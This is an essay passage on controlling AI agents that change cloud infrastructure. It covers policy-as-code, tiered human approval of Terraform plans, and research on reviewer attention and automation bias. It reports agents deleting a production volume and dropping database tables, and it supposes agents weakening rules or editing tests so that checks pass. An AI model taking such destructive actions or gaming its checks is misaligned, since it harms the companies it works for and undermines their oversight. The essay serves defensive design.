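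### Writing down the harms in advance

To replace a reviewer, a rule has to describe the harm before anyone proposes the change. Often this is easy. HashiCorp's *Defining OPA Policies* gives the examples of checking that production infrastructure goes to the correct region and blocking new deployments on Fridays. For the order database that an agent tried to encrypt, the useful rule is that no plan may delete a database. In Rego, the language of the rule-checking tool Open Policy Agent, it might look like this:

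```
deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.plan.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
}
```

A replacement includes a deletion, so this rule also blocks the one-line encryption change. It applies regardless of the hour or how sensible the pull request's description sounds.

At DataTalks.Club, the rule would have stopped the command that destroyed Grigorev's course platform if he had run everything through a service that enforced it. It would not have stopped his first plan, which only created resources. A cap on new resources would have stopped that plan, but teams tend to think of such a rule after an accident. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the volume directly through the hosting provider's interface, so no rule about Terraform plans would have applied.

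Narrow credentials cover that case better. HashiCorp recommends issuing cloud credentials for a single run and revoking them when it ends. It also recommends giving each project its own cloud account, so that an agent working on one project cannot create resources in another's. If PocketOS's token had permitted only changes to domain names, the agent could not have used it to delete anything.

Some toolmakers want to remove the dangerous action. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that warnings do not restrain agents, because the error message that appears when a command is blocked often includes the option that overrides the block. He blames this pattern for a case in which an agent dropped 87 database tables. Madden works for Prisma, whose database tool no longer has a command for wiping a database. "You can't say yes to a prompt that is never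 shown," he writes. The tool still lists specific deletions and lets a user accept them, and he concedes that no tool can stop a program with the database's password from connecting directly.

The main objection to rules is that they don't account for what anyone intended. The rule above treats a disused test database and the company's orders database alike. The company can either forbid legitimate deletions or let someone grant exceptions, which means a person is approving individual plans again. A plan can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong, for instance by opening a permitted kind of network path to the wrong supplier, and this error is harder to spot. An automated reviewer might catch some of these errors by comparing the plan with the ticket that requested it, but only if the ticket states the intention accurately.

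### Who can change the rules

A person or agent who can edit a rule can also weaken it. An agent told to make a failing check pass might exempt the order database from the rule, much as it might disable `prevent_destroy`. HashiCorp's approach is to enforce mandatory rules in the hosted service and withhold permission to override them, so that an agent cannot bypass a rule within its own change. HashiCorp also says that an agent should not weaken policy. The company that owns the database still has to decide which people may weaken it, and whether one of them can do so alone.

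Approving rules takes fewer decisions than approving plans, and a team can test a proposed rule against old plans before adopting it. But each decision matters more, because missing an overly broad exemption removes the protection from every later plan, which nobody may read, while missing a deletion in a plan lets only one bad change through. The harm is also harder to see during review, because the edit to the rule deletes nothing and the reviewer has to imagine the plans it would allow.

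The strong form of the case is weakest when, as Morris anticipates, agents can revise the tests and guidance they work under and teams apply some of those revisions automatically. A mistaken revision can then weaken the checks on later work without anyone having accepted it. Morris presents this as a step for teams to take as they gain confidence, but they would need grounds for that confidence other than the agents' record of passing tests they helped to revise.

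### Recovery as a substitute for prevention

Yates thinks that companies put too much effort into preventing failures and too little into recovering from them. He argues that teams are badly prepared for failures they rarely see, and that expecting failures leads teams to build systems that can cope with them. If a team can repair failed deployments quickly, he says, it matters less whether 1% or 2% of deployments fail, and the rate "might as well be 25%".

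Spotify has put some of this into practice. Its monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, among other things.

Staged rollout limits the damage in a similar way. A team changes a few servers, watches them, and continues if nothing breaks. This works well for a service with hundreds of interchangeable servers, but a team cannot try a change on 5% of a single order database. It can test the change on a copy instead. Prisma plans a service that will duplicate a production database, test a change on the duplicate, and back up the real database immediately before changing it.

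The objection is that deleted data may be unrecoverable. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both lost backups along with their databases. Even a good backup lacks orders placed after it was made, and no backup can undo a leak. Many companies also do not know whether their recovery process works. In DORA's 2019 survey, only 40% of respondents reported testing disaster recovery on production infrastructure at least once a year.

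Easy recovery is therefore a good reason to stop reviewing changes that a team has practised reversing. It is a much weaker reason where a mistake destroys or exposes data. Even Yates would keep an existing board for the riskiest changes, and he would want a colleague to review any other change before it could skip the board.

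## The case for reserving human approval for changes that are hard to undo

Some people would require human approval only for the few changes where a mistake would be permanent or do serious damage, and let the rest go ahead after automated checks. They think someone who knows the system can catch errors that no rule describes, but expect that person to read less carefully as the number of changes grows. A team that makes 100 changes a week and has five hours to review them can spend three minutes on each, or half an hour on each of the ten most dangerous.

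The same compromise appears in writing about agents in general. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking forbidden actions, allowing low-risk ones, and sending everything else to a person. Risk depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working example, a platform that runs scientific computing jobs. By default, its agents can read logs and edit the user's project files freely, but they must ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

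*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle tier, in which the agent acts and notifies the user. It also suggests that software could learn the tiers from users' behaviour, for instance by no longer asking about web searches if the user always approves them. This would be a bad idea for infrastructure because an engineer who approves every plan without checking it would train the software to stop asking. The tiers should depend on what a change can do, regardless of what people have approved before.

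### Sorting a plan into tiers

Terraform can convert a saved plan into JSON, which other programs can read. According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, the result has an entry for each resource, with its address (its name in the files), type and list of actions. A replacement appears as both "delete" and "create". The entry also gives the resource's settings before and after the change, and marks values that Terraform will know only after the apply.

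Suppose the company with the order database writes a sorting program. For each resource, the program checks whether Terraform will delete it and whether that type of resource stores data. It then compares the old and new values of settings that control network access, permissions and capacity. If it cannot classify something, it sends the plan to a person. The resource with the highest tier determines the tier of the whole plan. Ten changes might come out like this:

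| Change | Actions in the plan | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a cost label to a server | update | automatic |
| Create an alarm for low disk space | create | automatic |
| Replace one of twelve identical web servers | delete, create | automatic |
| Change the order database's port | update | one person |
| Cut the checkout service from six servers to none | update | one person |
| Delete a disused test database | delete | one person |
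| Open the order database's firewall to every internet address | update | two people |
| Let the web servers read every customer file | update | two people |
| Turn on encryption for the order database | delete, create | two people |
| Rename the order database in the files | delete, create | two people |

The web servers store no data, so the team can replace one as often as it likes. Changing the port or shutting down the checkout could interrupt sales, but an engineer can reverse either. Changes to the test database need one approver in case somebody has started using it for real work. The last four changes could permanently destroy or expose data. These are the company's judgements. The plan does not show which database matters, so the company has to keep its own list of important resources up to date.

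The right tier also depends on where the change happens. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes tiers for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. An agent could change running applications freely in development, with a notification in staging, and only with approval in production. Deletions would need approval even in development, and in production the agent would have to open a pull request to delete anything. The paper reports no measurements of how well this works.

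### What a deletion rule misses

A simpler rule would require human approval only for deletions. Of the ten changes above, it would flag four, including the harmless replacement of a web server. It would let through the port change, the checkout shutdown, the open firewall and the wider permission.

The firewall change is an update in place, and the totals line ends with "0 to destroy". It changes one range of addresses to `0.0.0.0/0`, which means the whole internet. If the database also has a public address, strangers can then try to log in. A sorting program can catch this only by comparing the old and new values, because narrowing the range changes the same setting.

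Widening a permission does no damage until someone uses it, perhaps months later and without going through Terraform, as the agent did at PocketOS. A program cannot easily judge how much access a change adds, because that can depend on permissions set elsewhere. The safe choice is to have a person approve every permission change, but this takes more time because such changes are common.

Renaming the database has the opposite problem, since the author intends no change to the database itself. HashiCorp's *Refactor modules* explains that Terraform by default treats a resource's new address as an instruction to destroy the old resource and create another. Moving a resource into a module has the same effect, and HashiCorp's *Migrating Resources into a Module in Terraform* warns of downtime or data loss. The deletion in the plan is real, so the sorting program is right to flag it. The approver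 should send the change back and ask for a `moved` block, which tells Terraform that the old and new addresses refer to the same resource. If someone later removes that block as clutter, Terraform will again plan a deletion wherever the move hasn't been applied yet.

Even a more elaborate rule can have gaps. Open Policy Agent's Terraform tutorial scores each plan, adding 10 points for deleting a server and 100 for deleting an autoscaling group, which is a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand. A plan that scores below 30 and changes no permissions can go ahead automatically. But databases aren't scored, so a plan that only deletes the order database would score zero and pass. The permission check would also miss changes, because it looks for resources of the type `aws_iam`, whereas the AWS provider uses longer names such as `aws_iam_role`. The tutorial is a teaching example that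 a company would have to extend, but any list of resource types will be incomplete. Changes to types that aren't on the list should therefore go to a person.

### The tfdrift demonstration

*Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) describes a small test of sorting by resource type and setting. Its tool, tfdrift, rates the severity of drift, meaning differences between the Terraform files and the real resources, such as a setting somebody has changed by hand. It rates changes to network access and permissions as critical, changes to storage encryption or database versions as high, and changes to labels as low. Any setting without a rule defaults to medium. The tool would therefore flag both the open firewall and the wider permission.

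Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes in a test environment with 847 AWS resources. Reporting only the changes that the tool rated high or critical cut alerts by 73%, to 17, and kept seven of the eight security changes. (The paper gives this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%.) The filter missed a change to the runtime (the language version) of a Lambda function, a small program that Amazon runs on demand. The tool rated this change medium, probably because no rule covered it.

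Eight security changes are too few for a reliable estimate, as Bhagvanthakur acknowledges. The reduction in alerts also depends heavily on the mix of changes. Autoscaling accounted for 34 of the 62 changes, so ignoring only those would have cut the alerts by 55%. The tool doesn't yet consider the new value of a setting, so it rates opening a firewall the same as closing it. Nobody measured whether engineers would have read the remaining 17 alerts more carefully, which the compromise relies on.

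### Risk by type of change

A company could also sort pull requests by the type of change. Barrak and colleagues had a language model label about 231,000 infrastructure pull requests, and used the labels to suggest which types of agent work a team might delegate and which need targeted review. Their figures for agents' pull requests include the following:

| Type of change | Broadens permissions | May destroy resources that hold data | Suggested group |
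| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modify existing settings | 10.4% | 7.5% | delegate |
| Extend a module with new resources | 24.1% | 5.6% | targeted review |
| Refactor | 2.0% | 15.2% | targeted review |
| Migrate to another platform or tool | 12.3% | 25.3% | targeted review |
| Remove or revert | 1.7% | 27.9% | targeted review |

Nearly a quarter of the extensions broaden permissions, which is further evidence against a rule that covers only deletions. The figure for refactoring fits the problem with renamed resources. New infrastructure also falls under targeted review, but for a different reason. When agents created infrastructure, they introduced a weakness 39.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people. One such weakness is keeping the state file outside shared storage, which is how Grigorev's trouble began.

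The destruction figures are tentative. The sample the researchers used to check the model's labels contained only three destructive changes, too few to tell how accurate the destruction label is. That label also includes changes that only might destroy something. The permission label passed the researchers' accuracy test. The researchers chose the thresholds for the groups, such as 15% for either risk, after seeing the results, and they call the groups exploratory. The groups apply only to agent work submitted under a developer's account, because maintainers were less likely to merge nearly every type of change when an agent openly proposed it.

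The "delegate" group is also riskier than its name implies. At least one in ten modifications broadens permissions, and others may destroy data. The line that encrypts the order database changes a setting on an existing resource, so it would count as a modification, and a team that delegated all modifications would apply it without human approval. The type of change can help a team decide where to look first, but only the plan shows what a particular change will do.

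### When the sorting is wrong

Some large companies sort changes with models trained on past incidents. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that releases low-risk code changes without human review and sends the rest to people. It has reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Meta selected the changes it expected to be safest, so the lower rate does not prove that skipping human review was harmless, and Adams and colleagues say the comparison is not a causal estimate. Meta also excludes sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting rules. It automatically releases changes from a set of agent instructions only after those instructions have gone 60 days without causing an incident.

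Models that score the risk of changes miss many dangerous ones. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), an early version of Meta's risk score caught 27.9% of severe incidents when Meta held back the riskiest tenth of changes, and 84.6% when it held back half. Adams and colleagues give 60% as an example of what the score can catch when the riskiest tenth is held back, which would still let through 40% of the changes that cause incidents.

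At the Royal Bank of Canada, staff rated the risk of their own changes in a questionnaire. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the questionnaire caught about 20% of the changes that later caused major incidents. The paper's model caught 63%, or 22 out of 35, but also flagged 18 harmless changes. False alarms would be a much bigger problem in daily use, because major incidents would be rarer than in the test, where about one in six changes had caused one. If the true rate were one in 1,000 and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 170 harmless changes for each dangerous one it caught. *Learning from Change* (2026), which studied similar predictions in another regulated setting, also attributes its models' many false alarms to the rarity of incidents, but still recommends handling low-risk changes automatically.

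Supporters of tiers can answer that sorting infrastructure changes takes less prediction than sorting changes to application code. Someone has to predict whether a code change will crash a website, but an infrastructure plan lists any database it will delete. A company can write rules for deletion, public access and permissions, and let a model add changes to the review queue but not remove them. It still needs deletion protection and backups for any changes it sorts wrongly.

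### Changes that stay below the threshold

Authors have a reason to keep their changes in the lowest tier. Arulpragasam and colleagues call risk questionnaires "easy to game", since people who know the scoring can adjust their answers. A score computed from the plan is harder to manipulate, but an author can still lower it by splitting the work. Under the Open Policy Agent tutorial's rule, deleting six servers scores 60 and needs review. Three pull requests that each delete two servers score 20 apiece, and all of them pass without review. An agent told to keep its pull requests small could do this without intending to avoid review.

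*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Meta that covered 15,794 of the riskiest changes and assigned an extra reviewer to about half. If authors tried to release a change without resolving the warning, a dialogue box prompted them for a reason. With the extra reviewer, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and almost 10% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. Paraspatki and colleagues explain that authors often rework a change to get it under the threshold, which spares them the extra review.

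The trial measured risk scores and review activity but not incidents, so it cannot show whether the reworked changes were safer or only received lower risk scores from the model. It also only modestly supports the idea that people will examine high-risk changes much more closely. Reviewers wrote about 6% more comments, but their active reading time rose by only 1%, and rejections did not change significantly. The trial left out configuration changes, so infrastructure reviewers might behave differently.

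Changes that are safe separately can also be harmful together, even if nobody is trying to avoid review. One pull request gives the order database a public address while its firewall is closed. A week later, another, whose author believes the database is private, opens the firewall. Grigorev's first plan had a similar problem within a single run, since each of the hundred or so new resources would have looked harmless by itself.

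A sorting program can partly deal with this by checking the end result as well as the edit. The JSON plan includes the expected settings of resources that are not changing, so the program could detect that the database will be both public and unprotected. It could also add up the scores from a week. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes limiting how many changes an agent can make in a given period, and Meta caps the daily number from each set of agent instructions. These measures work less well if the address and the firewall belong to separate Terraform projects, because neither plan shows both. The company would also need to scan the live cloud account.

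### Approvers who see only alarming changes

If people read only high-risk plans, they see less of the ordinary work on the system. They may find it harder to recognise what is unusual, and they lose some of the shared knowledge that review provides. Frequent false alarms could also lead reviewers to treat the high-risk label as a formality.

One remedy is to have engineers read a random sample of the automatic changes after release. This keeps them familiar with the system and can reveal sorting mistakes, though mostly common ones. If the program puts one change in 1,000 in the wrong tier, a sample of 100 has only about a one in ten chance of including such a change. Meta also waits a set time before releasing changes from automated sources that its system has approved, so that a person can still reject them.

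The sorting program should also show approvers why it sent them a plan. A plan may need two approvers because of one database and still list dozens of harmless resources. The JSON entry contains the database's address and the setting that forces its replacement, so the program can put both at the top of the request. If the request shows only a high-risk label, the approvers have to find the database in the plan themselves.

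## Whether reviewers can find a harmful change in a long plan

Most approvers would notice a deleted database in a plan with five entries, but they might miss it in a plan with several hundred. This is the first question on which the three views differ. The case for having a person approve every change depends on reviewers finding the harmful entry however long the plan is. Critics of routine approval doubt that reviewers can. Reserving approval for dangerous changes would require reviewers to catch only those, but a dangerous change can be one entry in a very long plan.

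### How a plan reaches 340 entries

A small edit can produce a long plan. Many teams tag every cloud resource with details such as its owner or cost centre, and Terraform's AWS provider lets them set these tags once for a whole project. Changing one of these tags makes Terraform update every resource that carries it. Similarly, a new version of a shared module can change resources in every service that uses it. Upgrading the provider can also produce a long plan if the new version adds a setting or records an existing one differently.

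Some entries appear in every plan. If a tag contains the current time, its value differs on each run, so Terraform always proposes an update. A plan can also list resources that nobody edited. When Terraform replaces a resource, the new identifier is "known after apply", and resources that refer to it may appear in the plan too.

Suppose a coding agent opens a pull request that changes a company's cost tag, upgrades its shared database module and releases new versions of some services. The plan might contain the following:

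| Source of the change | Entries | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New cost tag | 301 | update |
| Tag containing the current time | 12 | update |
| New settings from the database module | 18 | update |
| New versions of container definitions | 8 | replace |
| Order database, which the new module version encrypts | 1 | replace |

The totals line would read "Plan: 9 to add, 331 to change, 9 to destroy." Eight of the nine deletions would come from harmless replacements of container definitions, which specify the software Amazon should run. Terraform replaces these definitions at every release, so the approver has seen such replacements many times.

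An approver who spends ten minutes on this plan's 340 entries has less than two seconds for each. At four words a second, the approver can read the resource's address and little else. Spending 15 seconds on each entry would take 85 minutes.

A sensible approver would spend more time on some changes than on others. Terraform labels each replacement "must be replaced", so a text search finds all nine, and ten minutes allows more than a minute for each. That search doesn't find harmful updates. If one of the 18 module updates opens the database's firewall, the approver would find it only by reading that entry or thinking to search for `0.0.0.0/0`.

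### Size and speed in code review

The best-known limits on review size come from SmartBear, which sells code review software. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, the company's own account on AgileConnection, covers ten months at Cisco, ending in 2006. In that time, 50 developers used SmartBear's tool for 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a change exceeded 200 lines, and few when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. SmartBear recommends a limit of 200 lines, or 400 at most, and no more than an hour of reviewing at a time.

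By these limits nobody could review the 340-entry plan properly. At ten lines per entry it would have 3,400 lines, which would take more than eight hours at 400 lines an hour. (Plans are much more repetitive than program code, so a person can reasonably read them faster.)

The evidence for the limits is weaker than their popularity suggests. Conley explains in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that SmartBear did not fully trust the defect records in its own tool, so it counted defects from the discussions in a sample of 300 reviews. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of them. The study had no control group, and reviewers found defects at about the same hourly rate whatever the size of the change.

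At a steady hourly rate, a reviewer who spends an hour on each change and finds 15 defects scores 75 per thousand lines on a 200-line change but only 15 per thousand on a 1,000-line change, despite working equally well on both. The Cisco figures may therefore show only that people didn't spend five times as long on a change five times as long. That would still be a problem for an approver with ten minutes, but it wouldn't be evidence that attention fails at 400 lines.

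SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review*, which ends with an offer to try its review tool, now says that a review within the limits should find 70% to 90% of defects. The Cisco data cannot support such a percentage because nobody knew how many defects the code contained.

In an experiment, researchers can plant defects, so they know how many there are to find. For *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review three changes to a text editor. The reviewers saw 31 lines in two files for the small change, and 233 and 490 lines, in seven files each, for the two large ones. They found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones.

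Some of that gap could come from harder defects in the large changes, so Baum and colleagues also compared a single type of defect, two values passed to a function in the wrong order. In the small change, 76% of reviewers caught it. One of the large changes contained two such defects. Of the 25 people who reviewed that change before any other large one, 36% caught the first defect.

Baum and colleagues also tested working memory by having participants remember letters while doing sums. People with higher scores found somewhat more of the defects that require combining information from different places, but almost the same number of the defects visible in one place. Infrastructure plans can contain both kinds of defect. An approver can see that a database will be replaced from a single entry, but has to combine two entries to notice a public address behind an open firewall.

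Participants always reviewed the small change first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. They spent an average of 30 minutes on their first large review and 21 on the second. Another 24 people dropped out during the first large review and 13 during the second, so those who finished were probably more patient than most. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded people or just made them less willing to try. The distinction may not matter much to a company, since the approver misses the defect either way.

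### Where the harmful entry appears

Most code review tools list changed files alphabetically, and Terraform sorts a plan's entries by address, so the most dangerous change can appear anywhere in the list.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a file's position in a change affects how often reviewers find a defect in it. Each of the 106 participants reviewed a change with five files of similar length. The first and last files each contained a defect, and the researchers swapped those two files for about half the participants. One defect was a condition that left out a case described in the documentation. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. For the other defect, a missing `break` statement, the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

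Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, yet almost three-quarters thought file position had not affected whether they found the first defect. Developers are more worried about file order in general. In *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a survey of 1,355 developers, 64% were concerned that the default order could make them miss bugs.

The same research group then looked for the effect in 330,343 pull requests from 182 real projects on GitHub (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026, *Does Order Matter?*). They checked whether the next pull request to touch each file fixed a bug in it. It did for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. The difference is small, and the measure is rough. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" or "error" in the description of a commit (a saved set of edits), and by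 this measure reviewers missed a bug in more than half of all the files.

In the same study, each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so reviewers spread their comments more thinly over larger changes. The rate of later bug fixes was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, about the same as for those with more than 20, but only 35% for those with ten. Small pull requests may more often touch files that need repeated repair, and the data cannot separate that effect from the quality of the review. The experiments are therefore better evidence that size hurts detection, although they used far shorter material than a 340-entry plan.

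### Attention to rare targets

Psychologists have studied lapses of attention since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice its usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

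Mackworth's signals disappeared if nobody noticed them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such tasks with cancer screening, where an X-ray stays on display until the reader moves on. A plan also stays on the screen, and a ten-minute review is too short for the decline that Mackworth measured. His result is more relevant to an engineer who has been approving plans all afternoon.

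Another finding, the prevalence effect, is closer to the approver's situation. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of trials, in a simulated baggage screening task. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives the results:

| How often a target was present | Targets missed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% of trials | 7% |
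| 10% of trials | 16% |
| 1% of trials | 30% |

Researchers have found the same effect many times since. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists experiments with letters, driving hazards, baggage images and mammograms. One explanation is that people get into the habit of answering "nothing here" and do so too quickly. Another is that their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They favour the second explanation in their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

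Trained readers also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested mammogram readers in two settings. In the first, 1% of cases had cancer, and the readers believed they were doing their normal clinical work. In the second, half the cases had cancer, and the readers could tell it was an experiment. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that readers missed cancers in the first setting that they found in the second. The settings differed in more than prevalence, but the researchers argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced the misses.

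Most plans that reach an approver are presumably harmless, so approvers too may come to expect nothing harmful and stop looking early. Wolfe's miss rates do not apply to approvers, however, because the participants had to find a target by looking at a picture, whereas an approver can search a plan for words, count its deletions, consult the source files or ask the author. Unlike a tumour in a medical image, every deletion in a Terraform plan is also labelled.

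With deletions, then, the approver's difficulty is mostly in recognising the harmful one. The approver can find the nine replacements in seconds, but has to realise that the ninth differs from the eight harmless ones. The prevalence effect could occur here too if, say, 500 earlier replacements were all container definitions. With an open firewall or a wider permission, the approver has to both find the entry and recognise the danger, which makes searching a long plan much more like looking for a tumour. An attentive approver can probably catch a marked database deletion in a plan of any length, but it would be unwise to count on anyone finding an unmarked harmful update among 331.

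### Shortening and reordering the plan

The safest way to shorten a plan is to combine identical entries. A program can read the plan's JSON version and replace the 301 tag updates with a single line that gives the old and new tags and the number of resources. The approver loses no information, as long as the program checks that nothing else changes in any of those entries. The approver then has 39 entries to read, with about 15 seconds for each in a ten-minute review.

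Teams can also remove changes that appear in the plan on every run. It is better to fix the cause, for example by deleting the tag that contains the time. Terraform's `ignore_changes` setting can instead make it disregard differences in chosen attributes, but this is riskier because it also hides real changes. If a team ignores a firewall's address ranges to shorten the plan, the plan will not show that somebody has opened the firewall by hand.

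Listing deletions first takes little work, and the position experiment by Fregnan and colleagues gives it some support. However, Baum and colleagues compared an order that grouped related parts of a change with one that scattered them, and found no statistically significant difference. Putting deletions at the top could draw attention away from everything else, so the program should list new public access and wider permissions there too.

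*TerraProbe* (2026), a paper about detecting deceptive fixes in Terraform written with language models, recommends a similar search. A program would search the JSON plan for wildcards, the asterisks that can extend a permission to everything, and hold a fix for review if it contains one. *TerraProbe* also recommends that a person review every fix affecting a high-privilege resource, even if it passes all the automated checks.

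Splitting a plan into smaller ones helps less than it seems to if the total reading time stays the same. A reviewer who spends one minute on each of ten 34-entry plans still has less than two seconds per entry. Separating changes by purpose helps more. If the agent puts the new tag in its own pull request, that plan should contain only tag updates, and a program can confirm this. The database upgrade then gets its own short plan.

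Giving each system a separate state also shortens plans. More importantly, if the order database is not in the web servers' state, no plan for the web servers can delete it, whatever the approver overlooks. Grigorev's two projects did not have separate states. However, with separate states, an approver can no longer see in one plan how a change to one system affects another.

SmartBear recommends checklists, especially for noticing what is missing from a change, but the experimental evidence is mixed. In an experiment with 70 developers, most of them new to code review, a plain checklist seemed to help with one of two large changes, and a step-by-step version seemed to help only with the small change. Participants found few defects with either version, so the result is weak evidence about experienced engineers. A checklist for plans could at least require the approver to write down the expected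 number of additions and deletions before opening the plan, then compare them with the actual numbers. Grigorev did not make that comparison until his first apply had begun.

The prevalence effect has proved hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Detection increased only when they inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and told people how they had done, and this also produced more false alarms. A company could copy this by giving approvers regular practice on harmful plans, but the approvers would probably reject more harmless ones afterwards.

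A related idea is to hide test cases in the normal work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding such cases did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved, so a second approver who reads the plan independently may help as much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in 2026, still describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn.

### An experiment on real plans

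No published experiment appears to have tested how well reviewers find harmful changes in real infrastructure plans. All the evidence above comes from program code, images or simple displays, so the effect of a plan's length is a plausible inference.

A good experiment could adapt the mammography design. Researchers would recruit 60 engineers who already approve plans and, with their consent, occasionally add a harmful plan to their normal queue. The researchers would first make sure that nobody could apply it. If each engineer reviewed 20 plans a week for ten weeks, they would review 12,000 in total, of which 120, or 1%, could be planted. In a separate session, the same engineers would review similar plans, half of them harmful. Comparing how many harmful plans they caught in each setting would show how much rarity affects detection when reviewers can search the text.

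Some planted plans would replace a database alongside several harmless replacements. Others would open a firewall, widen a permission, or contain two entries that are dangerous only together. The researchers would randomly vary each plan's length, from 20 entries to 340, and list the entries either by address or with the riskiest first. They would record how long each engineer took, whether the engineer refused the planted plan for the right reason, and how many harmless plans were refused. With only 120 planted plans in the normal queue, they could compare long plans with short ones overall, but not every combination of length, order and type of harm.

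A company would learn the most from comparing how often engineers catch the database replacement and the open firewall. If engineers reliably caught the database replacement in long plans but missed the open firewall, the company could rely on them to catch deletions and focus on programs that flag the other dangerous changes. If they missed the database replacement too, even with the riskiest entries listed first, shortening the plan would not be enough, and the company would need deletion protection or an enforced rule that blocks the apply.

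## Whether passed checks and past success make reviewers less careful

A reviewer who could find the harmful entry in a plan may not look for it. By the time a pull request reaches a person, it has usually passed a validator, some tests and a security scan, and the agent's last 50 changes may have caused no trouble. Either could lead the reviewer to read less. Requiring approval for every change depends on reviewers staying careful through hundreds of uneventful plans. If most don't, critics of routine approval are right that it adds little.

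### Why a reviewer might read less

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. The psychologist Linda Skitka studied it for NASA, and her final report, *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong signal without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not report it.

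An approver makes a commission error if a scanner requires encryption and they accept the change even though the plan shows the database being replaced. It is an omission error if they never look at a firewall setting because the scanner has no rule about it. A green tick means only that none of the check's rules found a fault, but it looks like a positive finding, so it encourages omission errors in particular.

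Reviewers can often rely on a check for the faults it covers. Terraform's validator, for example, rejects setting names that do not exist, so a reviewer loses nothing by no longer looking for misspelt names. This reliance becomes bias when the reviewer also stops looking for faults that the check does not cover.

Habituation is a weakening response to something repeated and usually harmless, so it takes time to develop. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) separates it from a tool's immediate effect with a simple sum:

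τ = δ + Δ

Here τ is the tool's total effect on decisions after people have used it for a while, δ is the effect it would have on people seeing it for the first time, and Δ is the effect of habituation. A company could estimate all three by comparing reviewers who have had a scanner for months, reviewers who have just received it, and reviewers who have none. Habituation may make reviewers follow a scanner more readily if it has been reliable, or ignore it if it has often raised false alarms.

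Rubber-stamping means approving a change without inspecting it, whatever the reason. An approver may skip the inspection because of automation bias or habituation, but also because of a deadline or a wish not to annoy a colleague. The right remedy depends on the reason. For example, hiding the green tick that marks a passed check doesn't help a reviewer who has 40 plans to approve in one morning.

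### The flight simulator experiments

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

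Each student faced 100 events. In six of them the aid gave no prompt, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six (41%). Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%). In another six events the aid prompted students to do something that the gauges or map contradicted, and they complied an average of 3.92 times (65%).

Students with the aid still did better on average, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A company that adds a scanner may similarly have fewer faults overall but more of the kind the scanner misses, and it would be worse off if those included deleted databases.

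Students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain these errors. But students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Approvers have an easier task, since the joystick demanded constant attention and the signals soon disappeared, as in Mackworth's experiment.

Professional pilots also followed false signals. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions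 tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An approver might similarly remember checking a plan they never checked.

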